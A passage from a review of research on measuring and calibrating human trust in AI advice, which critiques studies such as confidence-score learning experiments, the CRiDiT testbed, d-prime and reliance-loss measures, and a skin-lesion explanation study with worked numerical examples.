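Yu and colleagues conclude that trust approaches system accuracy. The estimates support this for the better monitors, but the trust ratings can't, because the researchers rescaled each person's ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. A participant who only used 3, 4 and 5 would therefore appear to range from no trust to complete trust. The rescaled ratings show that people put the monitors in the right order, but not that their trust was at the right level.

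The paper also calls 70 per cent accuracy a threshold, because trust grew with monitors at or above that level and shrank with those below it. A simpler explanation is that people started out expecting roughly 70 per cent accuracy and adjusted their expectations towards the accuracy they saw. They had practised on a monitor that was always right, which may have raised their expectations. The researchers could have checked this explanation by asking people to estimate the monitor's accuracy before the first trial.

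### Learning to reinterpret a confidence score

Li and Steyvers tested a harder kind of learning in *Learning to Trust*. Two hundred people each completed 50 trials, in which they watched coloured dots for a second and then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score. They judged whether the AI was correct, earned a cent if they were right and immediately learned the outcome. The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so practice at counting couldn't help. The AI was right half the time, so neither could calling every answer correct. The only way to improve was to learn what the scores meant, and that differed between four randomly assigned groups:

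| Condition | Median confidence when AI correct (%) | Median confidence when AI wrong (%) | Right verdicts, trials 1–10 (%) | Right verdicts, trials 41–50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73 | 27 | 62 | 86 |
| Overconfident | 88 | 50 | 55 | 87 |
| Underconfident | 50 | 12 | 62 | 88 |
| Reversed | 27 | 73 | 42 | 69 |

Measuring only average trust would have missed almost all of this. In the first ten trials of the standard condition, participants judged 72 per cent of the correct answers and 48 per cent of the wrong answers to be correct. In the last ten, these figures were 90 and 18 per cent, but the overall share of answers judged correct had fallen only from 60 to 54 per cent. That share fell by about the same amount in the reversed condition, although only 69 per cent of participants' judgements there were right by the end.

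#### The model of learning

Li and Steyvers explain the results with a model that works in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 for a probability of 50 per cent, positive above it and negative below it. On each trial:

1. The participant sees a confidence score c, with log-odds x = ln(c/(1 − c)).
2. She forms a perceived accuracy v, with log-odds b + wx. Here b is her baseline trust, and w is her sensitivity to the score.
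3. She learns the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Her prediction error is δ = g − v.
4. She changes b by α_b × δ and w by α_w × δ × x, where α_b and α_w are learning rates.

A user with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every confidence score at face value. A user with w = 0 ignores the scores, and one with a negative w trusts the AI more when it is less confident. The learning rates can differ depending on whether the AI was right or wrong.

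Take a participant in the overconfident condition with b = 0.60 and w = 0.70, close to the estimated average at the start. The AI gives an answer with 70 per cent confidence, so x = 0.85. Her log-odds are 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.85 = 1.19, which means that she expects the AI to be right with a probability of 77 per cent. It is wrong, so δ = −0.77. The estimated learning rates after an error in this condition were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, which gives

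b = 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.25

w = 0.70 − 0.05 × 0.77 × 0.85 = 0.67

The next time she sees the AI report 70 per cent confidence, she will expect it to be right 69 per cent of the time. The error also lowers her trust at other scores, from 65 to 56 per cent when the AI's confidence is 50 per cent, and from 89 to 85 per cent when it is 90 per cent.

Over the 50 trials, estimated baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 in the overconfident condition and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 in the underconfident one. The model's predictions matched 75 per cent of participants' verdicts, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. A stronger baseline, always predicting that participants would be right, would have matched between 69 and 88 per cent of their verdicts in the last ten trials.

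#### People who did not learn the reversed scores

In the reversed condition, 44 per cent of participants failed to get more than 60 per cent of their verdicts right over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15 per cent in each of the other conditions. The true failure rate may be a little higher, because someone guessing would pass that mark about 13 per cent of the time.

Average sensitivity in this condition ended at −1.2, but learners reached −2.15 and non-learners 0.01, so the average describes neither group well. Even the non-learners had probably learned something, since they began by trusting high scores more and ended by ignoring the scores. But they didn't start trusting low scores more. Something similar happened with the drinking glasses. A monitor that is right 30 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions is useful if people do the opposite of what it recommends. Yet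 in the last five trials, people who estimated a monitor's accuracy at 10 per cent or less still followed it 45 per cent of the time.

#### How far the result carries over

The scores in this experiment were far more informative than those of real models. In the standard condition, Li and Steyvers drew the scores from distributions which imply that an answer with 60 per cent confidence was right about 96 per cent of the time, so the "standard" scores weren't calibrated in the usual sense. Participants mainly had to find the right cut-off. Learning would probably be slower with less informative scores, such as those of the language models that Steyvers and colleagues tested.

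Li and Steyvers list three limitations: the session took only about nine minutes, feedback was immediate, and participants couldn't check answers themselves. They don't know whether people would remember the mapping a week later. They also inferred participants' starting beliefs from their verdicts instead of asking.

### Recovering from confident mistakes

An earlier paper, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), tested how people respond when a reliable confidence score suddenly misleads. Participants saw 60 invented trivia questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence score. They judged whether each answer was correct, bet up to 10 cents on their verdict and then saw whether they had won or lost. For one group, the scores were informative throughout. Another group had ten normal questions, then five wrong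 answers with 70 to 100 per cent confidence, then 45 normal questions.

The five confident mistakes had a lasting effect. Participants who saw them bet an average of 5 cents and correctly judged 78 per cent of answers, compared with 7 cents and 89 per cent in the control group. A third group instead saw five correct answers given with very low confidence, which did less damage. After the disruption, participants earned 5.2 cents per question in the control group, 4.2 after the underconfident answers and 4.0 after the confident mistakes.

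Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident mistakes:

| Confident mistakes | Average bet, up to question 40 (cents) | Average bet, after question 40 (cents) | Right verdicts, up to question 40 (%) | Right verdicts, after question 40 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 92 | 92 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 87 | 88 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 84 | 82 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 86 | 90 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 80 | 86 |
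| 9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 72 | 84 |

After the AI had made five or more mistakes, people largely relearned to judge when it was right as the session went on, but they became only slightly more willing to bet money on it.

The researchers use the bet as a measure of trust in the AI, but participants were betting on their own verdicts about its answers. Someone who is sure that an answer is wrong should bet 10 cents, which would count as the highest possible trust. A participant who bets less is less sure of her verdict or more careful with her money, but doesn't necessarily expect the AI to be wrong.

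Slow recovery isn't necessarily undertrust either. Under the rules that generated the scores, a participant would see two or three answers with at least 70 per cent confidence among the first ten questions, all of them correct. After the five mistakes, only about a third of such answers so far would have been right. By question 60, the figure would have climbed back to about three-quarters. A participant who remembered everything but didn't know that the fault was over would still have good reason to be wary. Her trust would seem far too low when compared with the accuracy of the repaired AI, whose highly confident answers were always right. A study in which the model changes should report how far trust is from both the model's current accuracy and its record so far.

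When the confident mistakes were all about mathematics or all about trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on questions of that kind and also fell by 0.53 cents on the other kind.

### Labelling trust while people work

Some designers want to detect miscalibration as it happens, so that a system can respond. The *CRiDiT* testbed does this after every exchange with a chatbot by subtracting an estimate of trustworthiness from an estimate of trust. Fifteen people tried it on hiring, financial and legal tasks, for a total of 144 steps.

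The human side, H, started from a questionnaire and then depended mainly on whether the user accepted each response, and less on ratings. The machine side, M, started at 0.925, the language model's score on the knowledge test MMLU, and changed when a hidden observer recorded that something had gone well or badly. The observer also planted flaws in some responses. The starting values of H ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, all below M, so the system labelled all 15 people as undertrusting before they had asked the chatbot anything.

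One participant in the legal scenario started with H at 0.658. The label depends on which figure stands for the machine and how large a gap the designer tolerates:

| Machine-side estimate | Gap | Label with a threshold of 0.06 | Label with a threshold of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.925 (used in the study) | −0.267 | Undertrust | Undertrust |
| 0.80 | −0.142 | Undertrust | Good calibration |
| 0.65 | +0.008 | Good calibration | Good calibration |
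| 0.55 | +0.108 | Overtrust | Good calibration |

The person's trust is the same in every row. A wrong label can also do harm, because the system responds to undertrust by telling users that it generally performs well and that they can rely on it.

The developers set the thresholds at 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial and 0.08 for hiring, so that the system would react soonest where mistakes were most serious. But it reacted least often in legal tasks, on 64 per cent of steps, compared with 82 per cent in financial tasks and 69 per cent in hiring, because the gaps in the legal sessions happened to be smaller. Across all sessions, a threshold of 0.02 would have labelled 94 per cent of steps as miscalibrated, and one of 0.30 only 9 per cent.

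Timing also creates false alarms. At the fifth step of the same legal session, the observer recorded a flaw and M fell from 0.730 to 0.492. H stayed at 0.876 because the participant hadn't yet rated the flawed response, so the system logged its largest overtrust gap of the session. One step later, H fell to 0.650. The gap can also narrow without the user learning anything. Correcting a response raised M by design, so the gap narrowed on all six overtrusting steps where a correction occurred, even though H rose on three of them.

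*CRiDiT* identifies most of these faults itself and recommends basing the starting estimate on similar tasks, or giving no label until enough evidence has accumulated. Gathering enough evidence may take many checked outputs. Suppose a user correctly believes that a model is right 80 per cent of the time, and the system estimates the model's accuracy from 20 checked outputs. With a threshold of 0.06, the system would wrongly label her as overtrusting or undertrusting about 40 per cent of the time by chance alone. Estimating the model's accuracy to within 6 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 170 checked outputs, but the sessions in this trial averaged fewer than ten steps.

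## Behaviour and other substitutes for trust ratings

The *CRiDiT* testbed inferred people's trust mainly from whether they accepted a chatbot's responses. Many researchers go further and don't ask about trust at all. They record what people do with a model's output and treat that as trust, which avoids interruptions and gives data on every case. Others ask users whether their trust is right, or track their eyes. All these measures also respond to things other than trust:

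| Measure | What else can change it | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement: the final answer matches the AI's | The user would have given that answer anyway | Ask for an answer before showing the AI's |
| Switching: the user drops her own answer for the AI's | How sure she was of her own answer | Ask how sure she is of it |
| Delegation: she hands over a case before seeing the AI's answer | Her skill, the effort, whether she likes the task | Ask how likely the AI is to be right |
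| d-prime: she accepts right advice more often than wrong | How well she can do the task alone | Measure her accuracy without the AI |
| Self-assessed calibration: she says her trust is right | How much she trusts the AI | Compare her trust with the AI's record |
| Eye movements | Workload and difficulty | Vary the difficulty but not the AI's accuracy |

### Agreement with the AI

Suppose Maya and Tom each answer 100 multiple-choice questions with a model's help, and each ends up giving the model's answer to 80 of them. Anyone who saw only their final answers would conclude that they trust the model equally. Asking for a first answer, before the model's appears, separates them:

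| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| First answer same as the model's | 80 | 30 |
| First answer different | 20 | 70 |
| Switched to the model's answer | 0 | 50 |
| Final answer same as the model's | 80 | 80 |
| Share of disagreements in which the user switched (%) | 0 | 71 |

Maya knows the subject and kept her own answer every time the model disagreed with her, while Tom copied the model's answers. If the developer replaced the model with a worse one, Tom's answers would get worse and Maya's would stay the same.

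Users who are skilled or have few options often agree with a model by coincidence. If a person and a model are each right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 82 per cent of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), even if the person never looks at the model's answers.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* measured how often people agreed with a language model without first asking for their own answers. The researchers gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with two possible answers, along with the model's responses, four of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. In the group that saw no information about the model's uncertainty, final answers matched about 82 per cent of the model's correct answers and about half of its wrong ones. People could have matched half of the wrong answers because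 they believed those answers, or because they ignored the model and guessed.

Agreement is more useful for comparing randomly assigned groups that answer the same questions, because coincidental agreement should be about equally common in each. Agreement was 73 per cent in the group that saw the words the model was unsure of highlighted, and 67 per cent in the group that didn't. The highlighting probably caused the difference, but without people's first answers we can't tell whether they copied the model more or found its reasoning easier to follow and came to share its conclusion. The groups' average confidence in the model's answers hardly differed (3.62 with highlighting and 3.58 without it, on a five-point scale).

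### Switching to the AI's answer

Recording a user's answer before she sees the AI's lets researchers count only the cases in which she gave up her own answer for the AI's. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), participants said whether each of 30 photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw an AI's answer with a confidence score and could change their own. The AI was right on 70 per cent of the photographs in all three groups of 42 people, but its average confidence was 60 per cent in one group, 70 in another and 80 in the third. Their adoption rates were 40, 57 and 70 per cent respectively.

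Li and colleagues define the adoption rate as the share of all tasks on which people switched to the AI's answer, but these percentages must be shares of the tasks on which people first disagreed with the AI. People working alone got about 65 per cent of the photographs right, so they and the AI must both have been right on at least 35 per cent. People could not switch on those tasks because they had already given the AI's answer, which leaves at most 65 per cent of all tasks on which they could have switched.

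The paper's disuse rate, the share of tasks on which people did not switch to the AI's correct answer, is easier to misread. In the group whose AI had the right average confidence, the rate was 73 per cent, yet the AI's advice raised accuracy by 12 points. The rate probably includes photographs that participants had already got right, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean they rejected good advice. If they were right alone on 65 per cent of the photographs the AI got right, they could have switched to the correct answer only on the other 35 per cent. They switched on 27 per cent of all the photographs the AI got right, so they would have turned down fewer than a quarter of the correct answers they needed.

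Switching also depends on how sure people are of their own answers. A user may switch only when she was guessing, even though her opinion of the AI hasn't changed. She may also switch because she recognises the AI's answer as one she had forgotten.

#### Confidence labels that point the wrong way

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, used first answers to study how people respond to an AI's stated confidence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. A simulated AI was right on ten of them and expressed high, medium or low confidence. Its advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 points on the eight puzzles where it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, but by only 2 points on the seven where it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence.

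One of their measures, conservatism bias, covers the puzzles that a participant first got wrong and the AI got right. It divides how often people kept their wrong answer by how often they switched to the right one, so a value of 1 means that they did both equally often. It was 0.54 when the AI's confidence was high and 6.29 when it was low. A companion measure, automation bias, covers the puzzles that a participant first got right and the AI got wrong. It divides how often people switched by how often they kept their answer, and it was 0.14 when the AI's confidence was low and 0.46 when it was high.

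Fregosi and colleagues use "bias" for keeping your own answer when an adviser admits to being unsure, which is a harsh word for it. They also call the eight puzzles "calibrated" and the seven "miscalibrated", but calibration is a property of many outputs together, and even a perfectly calibrated AI is sometimes confident and wrong. Over the whole session, the high and low labels pointed the right way eight times and the wrong way seven times, so they carried almost no information. The experiment is good evidence that people believe such labels, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because the two sets contained different puzzles and everyone saw them in the same order.

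Switching can't measure reliance when a participant's first answer already matches the AI's. Fregosi and colleagues therefore ask people how confident they are before and after the advice. On their score for appropriate reliance, participants get credit for a shared correct answer if they become more confident in it, and for a shared wrong answer if they become less confident. The idea is good, but someone who starts at the top of the four-point scale can't become more confident, so she gets no credit for a shared correct answer. Participants also get credit for every correct final answer given against wrong advice, so people who are good at puzzles score well even if they ignore the AI.

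### The same trust, different decisions

People who trust a model equally may still treat its output differently. Suppose a translator believes that a model's version of a clause has an 80 per cent chance of being correct. She can accept it, pay a colleague who finds and corrects any error, or translate the clause herself. At first, an error would cost £10, the colleague charges £3, and her own version would be right 70 per cent of the time. The table shows the expected cost of each option, ignoring her own time, and how her choice changes with her circumstances:

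| Situation | Accept | Have it checked | Translate it herself | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | £2 | £3 | £3 | Accept |
| She is more skilled (95 per cent right) | £2 | £3 | 50p | Translate it herself |
| Checking costs only £1 | £2 | £1 | £3 | Have it checked |
| An error would cost £50 | £10 | £3 | £15 | Have it checked |
| An error would cost £50, she doesn't know the language and no colleague is free | £10 | – | – | Accept |

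Her trust judgment is 80 per cent in every row. Her acceptance in the last row looks like high trust, but she accepts because she has no alternative, just as the driver followed an app she distrusted because she had no map.

A researcher can test for these influences by changing one of them while keeping the model and the evidence about it the same. Holstein and colleagues changed the payment and cut the acceptance of AI answers by three-quarters. If people's behaviour changes but the probabilities they state don't, their trust has probably stayed the same. To find out whether people use a model only because they have no alternative, the researcher can offer a second source of known accuracy and see how accurate it has to be before they prefer it.

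### Delegation before seeing the answer

In some studies, people must decide whether to hand a case to the AI before they see its answer, so their decision can't reflect coincidental agreement with that answer or how convincing it looks.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment of this kind. Seventy-two online workers predicted whether people in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts about each person, such as age, education and occupation. The workers gained 5 cents for each right prediction and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. To bring the workers' accuracy close to the model's, the researchers trained them and showed, beside each fact, how many out of ten people with that characteristic earned more than $50,000.

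Zhang and colleagues varied three things. Half the participants saw the model's prediction, and the other half had to choose, without seeing it, between delegating to the model and deciding for themselves. Half saw the model's confidence, in the form "correct *N* times out of 10". Half worked with a model that they knew had no information about marital status, the most useful of the eight facts. Everyone learned after each case whether the decision was right.

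Showing the confidence score helped people rely on the model more where it was more likely to be right, even when they delegated blindly. In a second experiment, explanations of individual predictions had no detectable effect of this kind. The first experiment had only nine people in each of its eight combinations, too few to say much about how the three factors interact.

Even blind delegation does not measure trust alone. In the classic account, as Biswas and colleagues describe it, users decide whether to delegate by comparing their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves, so a study needs to measure both. Biswas and colleagues also use "delegation" for accepting an answer or code that the user has already seen, so readers should check what participants knew when they delegated.

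People may have further motives for how they use AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of giving advice. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 university students used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. Trust dropped most sharply for an email task of only moderate importance, where it averaged 3.10 out of 5 and the wish to approve the action first averaged 4.65. A more important task whose result students could verify caused no such reaction. Students also regretted letting the agent act without a preview even when they rated its work as successful. The sample is small, but the results suggest that people may withhold a task because they can't undo the action or hide it from others, not because they expect the agent to get it wrong.

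People may also keep a task because they enjoy it or want to call the result their own. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about agents in everyday life and work, therefore asks separately about trust in the agent and about whether automation would make the activity less valuable or fulfilling. Evidence on how closely trust and delegation are related is mixed. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites one study in which trust was a primary driver of delegation and another in which reported trust and actual reliance diverged.

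### Accepting right advice more often than wrong

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, provides a measure called d-prime. Applied to AI advice, it is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of right advice a user accepts, F is the share of wrong advice she accepts, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If Olu accepts 90 per cent of right advice and 20 per cent of wrong advice, his d′ is 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12. If Petra accepts 50 per cent of right advice and 1.7 per cent of wrong advice, her d′ is 0 − (−2.12), also 2.12. When half the advice is right, Olu accepts 55 per cent of it and Petra only 26 per cent.

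So d-prime measures discrimination, but not whether someone accepts too much or too little advice. The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], comes from the same theory and measures reluctance to accept advice. Petra's value is 1.06 and Olu's is −0.22, so Petra is the more reluctant of the two.

*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) uses d-prime (d′) to measure trust calibration. It analyses data from 93 students who identified the type and heading of 96 ships through a simulated periscope. A talking aid called SAM gave advice that was right half the time. For one group, SAM's voice rose on whichever part of its answer was wrong. For the others, the voice was monotone or rose and fell at random. Average d′ was 4.54 with the informative voice, 2.06 with the monotone and 2.16 with the random one.

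Students learned what the informative tone meant before they began, and it revealed every error, so their score is close to the highest possible. If someone accepts all the right advice and none of the wrong, z is infinite, and researchers have to adjust the proportions, often by counting half an error in each group. With 48 right and 48 wrong pieces of advice, the maximum d′ is then 4.62, but with eight of each it is 3.07. Two studies of different lengths can therefore report different scores for users who make no errors.

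A larger problem is that users' own skill raises their d-prime. A student might identify 90 per cent of the ships correctly in all conditions and accept SAM's answer only when it matches hers. She would then accept 90 per cent of its right answers and at most 10 per cent of its wrong ones, so her d-prime would be at least 2.56. That is above the average in both groups without the helpful voice, even though she has learned nothing about when SAM fails. Carter and colleagues didn't record students' first answers, so they couldn't identify such students. Random assignment still makes the comparison between voices fair.

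Even without cues from SAM's voice, the students could have learned when it fails. Its error rates imply that it was right about every ship in clear weather and every near ship in haze, and wrong about all the rest. Before SAM spoke about each ship, the researchers could have asked the students how likely it was to be right. Their answers would have distinguished students who had noticed the pattern from those who merely compared SAM's answers with their own.

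Questionnaire scores were an unreliable guide to this ability. Across all students, the correlation between d′ and scores on the TOAST questionnaire was 0.36. It was 0.57 among those who heard the informative voice, but practically zero among those who heard the random one.

### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong places

The last row of Maya and Tom's table shows reliance as Guo and colleagues define it. To separate the cost of following the AI too often or too seldom from the cost of following it in the wrong cases, they compare four quantities:

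1. The baseline, R₀, is what a person would earn by always following the AI or by always keeping her own answer, whichever pays better.
2. The benchmark, R, is what an ideal decision-maker would earn by looking at each case and both answers, and choosing the answer more likely to be right.
3. The mis-reliant benchmark, Rₘ, is what that ideal decision-maker would earn if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the participant did, but could choose the cases.
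4. B is what the participant actually earned.

Reliance loss is (R − Rₘ)/(R − R₀), and discrimination loss is (Rₘ − B)/(R − R₀). Dividing by R − R₀ expresses each loss as a share of what good judgment could add.

For example, a doctor reads 100 scans, and each reading is either right or wrong. She and a model agree on 60 scans and are right on 54 of them. They disagree on the other 40, of which 20 are sharp and 20 are blurred. The model is right on 18 of these sharp scans and 6 of the blurred ones. The doctor follows the model on 30 of the 40, regardless of whether the scans are sharp or blurred.

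| Policy | Expected right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keep her own answer | 70 |
| Always follow the model (R₀) | 78 |
| Follow it on sharp scans only (R) | 86 |
| Follow it on 30 scans, chosen as well as possible (Rₘ) | 82 |
| What she does (B) | 76 |

Her reliance level is 75 per cent and the ideal is 50, so she over-relies. She loses 4 right answers as a result, a reliance loss of 4/8 = 0.5. She loses another 6 by following the model on the wrong scans, a discrimination loss of 6/8 = 0.75. Warning her to rely on the model less would do harm. If she followed it on only 20 of the 40 scans, still without regard to sharpness, she could expect 74 right answers instead of 76. She needs to learn to consider whether a scan is blurred when deciding whether to follow the model.

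Guo and colleagues found the same thing when they reanalysed real data from a study by Bansal and colleagues. In that study, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little, and far less than following it on the wrong questions did.

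A second reanalysis concerned an experiment in which Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and measured trust by how often participants accepted the AI's predictions. According to Zhang and colleagues, the AI was right 87 per cent of the time and people alone 51 per cent. Participants in every condition would therefore have done better by always following the AI, and even perfect use of their own judgments would have added little. In such a task, anything that persuades people to accept more of the AI's answers improves their accuracy, whether or not it helps them see when the AI is wrong.

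The framework is hard to apply in practice because calculating R requires knowing how likely each answer was to be right, and in most studies every case is different. In their main results, Guo and colleagues treat the outcomes as if an ideal decision-maker could have known them, which overstates both the ideal performance and the discrimination loss. They also grouped similar cases to get a lower estimate, and their conclusions held.

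These losses also don't show what users believe. The doctor might think the model reads blurred scans well, or she might know it doesn't but be too tired to look again. The losses would be the same in either case. A probability rating for each scan would distinguish the two.

### Asking users whether their trust is right

In some surveys, people judge their own calibration. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026), 342 AI users in South Korea each thought of one system they had used and rated their agreement with statements about it. Three of the statements measured "trust calibration", by which Rehman means how far users believe that they trust the system as much as its performance warrants and can tell when it deserves their trust. The survey collected no performance data and didn't record which system each person had in mind.

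People who trusted their system more also thought their trust was better calibrated (standardised coefficient 0.63), and people who thought their trust was better calibrated reported relying on the system more (0.60). Rehman warns that these are perceptions, and that people who trust a system may feel confident in their trust even when it is excessive. One of the three calibration statements was "I rely on the system appropriately", so part of the link with reliance may come from this shared wording.

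A deeper problem with asking users whether they trust a model the right amount is that people rarely hold opinions they believe are wrong. A user who noticed that she trusted a model too much would presumably start to trust it less, and would then feel once more that her trust was about right. Users of a model that is 60 per cent accurate and users of one that is 95 per cent accurate may therefore all say that they trust their model the right amount.

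Self-assessment is still interesting alongside a real measurement. After 20 outputs, a researcher could ask a participant how close she thinks her ratings came to the model's accuracy, then compare her answer with the actual gap. This could identify people who overtrust a model but are sure they don't, who may be the hardest to help.

### Eye movements

Researchers can track people's eyes continuously without asking them anything. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, trained a classifier to recognise overtrust and undertrust from the gaze of ten people who supervised a simulated alarm system. The alarm system was right 50, 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the session. Two of the most useful signals were how long people spent moving their eyes between points and how that compared with the time they spent looking at one spot.

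The classifier can only be as good as its training labels, which came from a questionnaire. Participants filled it in after every six alarms, and a mathematical model estimated the scores in between, so about five in six scores are estimates. Wang and colleagues converted the scores to a scale of 0 to 100 and compared them with the system's reliability. They counted a score as calibrated if it was within 5 per cent of the reliability.

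For a system that is right 80 per cent of the time, trust scores from 76 to 84 count as calibrated. A participant who averages 5.5 on the seven-point questionnaire scores 75 under one rescaling formula, which counts as undertrusting, and 79 under another, which counts as calibrated. The researchers had also told participants how reliable the system would be, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a participant expected more errors.

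The classifier correctly classified 88 per cent of the segments labelled as undertrust but only 51 per cent of those labelled as overtrust, the state in which a supervisor is most likely to miss a false alarm. People also look around more when a display is crowded or a task is hard. Before using gaze to measure trust, researchers should vary the difficulty while holding the system's accuracy constant, and test the classifier on people whose data were not used to train it.

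Gaze is better suited to measuring what people monitor. If a supervisor never looks at the part of the screen that would reveal a false alarm, she isn't checking for one, whatever her reasons.

### Do well-calibrated users perform better?

*Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* (Merritt, Lee and colleagues, 2015) examines how the calibration of people's trust in an automated aid is associated with their performance on a task they do with it. This kind of association is hard to interpret because people who are good at a task may also be good at judging the aid. They could then be better calibrated and more successful without one causing the other.

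Calibration can also improve without affecting decisions. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time and its users are right 60 per cent of the time on their own. One user thinks the model is always right, and another gives every output an 80 per cent chance of being right. Both should follow the model every time, and if they do, both will be right in 80 per cent of cases. The first user's 20 points of overtrust makes no difference until that user faces a decision where a one-in-five chance of error matters, such as whether to have an output checked.

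Knowing which outputs are doubtful helps only people who can improve on them. Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores improved trust calibration but did not by themselves improve decisions. They suggest that better decisions also depend on whether people know things that make up for the model's errors. If a model is 60 per cent likely to be right on each of 20 cases, a user who is also right 60 per cent of the time gains nothing by using her own answers instead, while a user who is right 80 per cent of the time gains about four correct answers. Steyvers and colleagues also found that calibration improved but answers did not.

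An experiment that improves calibration for a random half of its participants gives clearer evidence than a correlation. Li and colleagues came close to this by repeating their photograph task with 126 new people. They told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback during ten practice photographs. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem, compared with just over a quarter in the earlier run.

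Their decisions were no better. Among people with the overconfident AI, the adoption rate fell from 70 to 46 per cent, but the AI's advice improved their accuracy by 8.0 points, about the same as the earlier 7.2. They were right to stop believing the confidence scores, but they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more of both the correct and incorrect ones.

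### The case for recording behaviour

Despite these problems, behaviour can reveal effects that ratings miss. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, average trust in the AI's predictions was 4.99 out of 7 for the underconfident AI, 5.17 for the well-calibrated one and 5.22 for the overconfident one, and the differences were not statistically significant. A researcher with only those scores might have concluded that the AI's confidence didn't matter. But participants later followed the overconfident AI in 70 per cent of disagreements and the underconfident one in 40 per cent. The comparison puts ratings at a slight disadvantage, because participants gave one overall rating before the main task began. Asking them for a probability for each photograph might well have shown the effect.

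*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* shows why researchers should log how often people check a model's answers, as well as the final answers people give. One version of its interface displayed the uncertainty of each step in the model's reasoning. People agreed with the model 67 per cent of the time with or without this display, and their confidence in its answers didn't differ significantly. But with the display, they clicked a link on 32 per cent of questions instead of 56 per cent, and searched the web on 25 per cent instead of 34 per cent. At work, fewer checks could mean more uncaught errors, and researchers who recorded only ratings and agreement would have missed this risk.

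People's actions don't always follow from their stated beliefs. Guo and colleagues' third reanalysis used an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people estimated the probability that a defendant would be re-arrested and also gave a yes-or-no prediction. No single probability cut-off explained the yes-or-no predictions, and people did better on the probabilities than on the predictions. Researchers studying what happens to defendants need to look at the predictions.

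Ratings and behaviour are most informative together. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes recording each step people hand over to the AI while answering questions about a video, such as finding the relevant scene or drafting the answer. Trust questions before the task, at set points and after planned failures would show where trust and delegation don't match.

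For single outputs, it is useful to record the user's first answer, her estimate of the probability that the AI is right, any checks she makes and her final answer. Suppose two users accept the same wrong output without checking it. The one who gave it a 95 per cent chance of being right needs better information about when the model fails. The one who gave it a 55 per cent chance already had doubts, so a quicker way to check would help her more than another warning.

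## A skin-lesion study examined step by step

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, which Ventura, Katzke and colleagues published in May 2026, is one of the more careful experiments in the field. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, recruited a representative British sample, asked participants about single cases as well as the whole system, and made their data public. Most of the study's weaknesses come from methods that many other studies use.

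### The interface

Participants judged a program that tells melanomas from harmless moles. *SkinSplain*, by Katzke, Yalçıner and colleagues, describes the web application behind it. They built it partly because, according to a survey they cite, only one in five papers that propose a new way to explain AI predictions includes a user study. The classifier has an AUC of 0.95 on unseen images. Its accuracy can differ from this figure because accuracy depends on the score at which a lesion counts as malignant.

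In the full application, users choose an image, blur or brighten it, and watch the prediction change. The experiment used a fixed version with three displays for each lesion:

- a malignancy score, from 0 (confidently benign) to 10 (confidently malignant)
- a reliability score on the same scale, based on how closely the image resembles the training data
- a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction

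Neither score is the probability that the prediction is correct. Katzke and colleagues map the classifier's log-odds linearly onto the malignancy scale. If the scale ran from log-odds of −5 to 5 (these limits are invented), a score of 7 would mean log-odds of 2, or an 88 per cent chance of melanoma. The reliability score measures how familiar a mole looks, and the classifier can be wrong about a familiar one.

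The application puts its scores on the same scale as the trust slider so that users can compare them easily. This can distort the measurement, because a participant who sees a reliability score of 7 may simply set her trust to 70. The average rating would then depend on how the developers scaled the score.

### The design

The 418 participants spent an average of 34 minutes on the study and earned £7.20. All of them read about the benefits and risks of medical AI, learned a standard checklist for suspicious moles (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution) and saw how the interface worked. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five onboarding conditions. A control group got little further information, another group read about the system's limitations, and the other three saw positive examples, negative examples or both.

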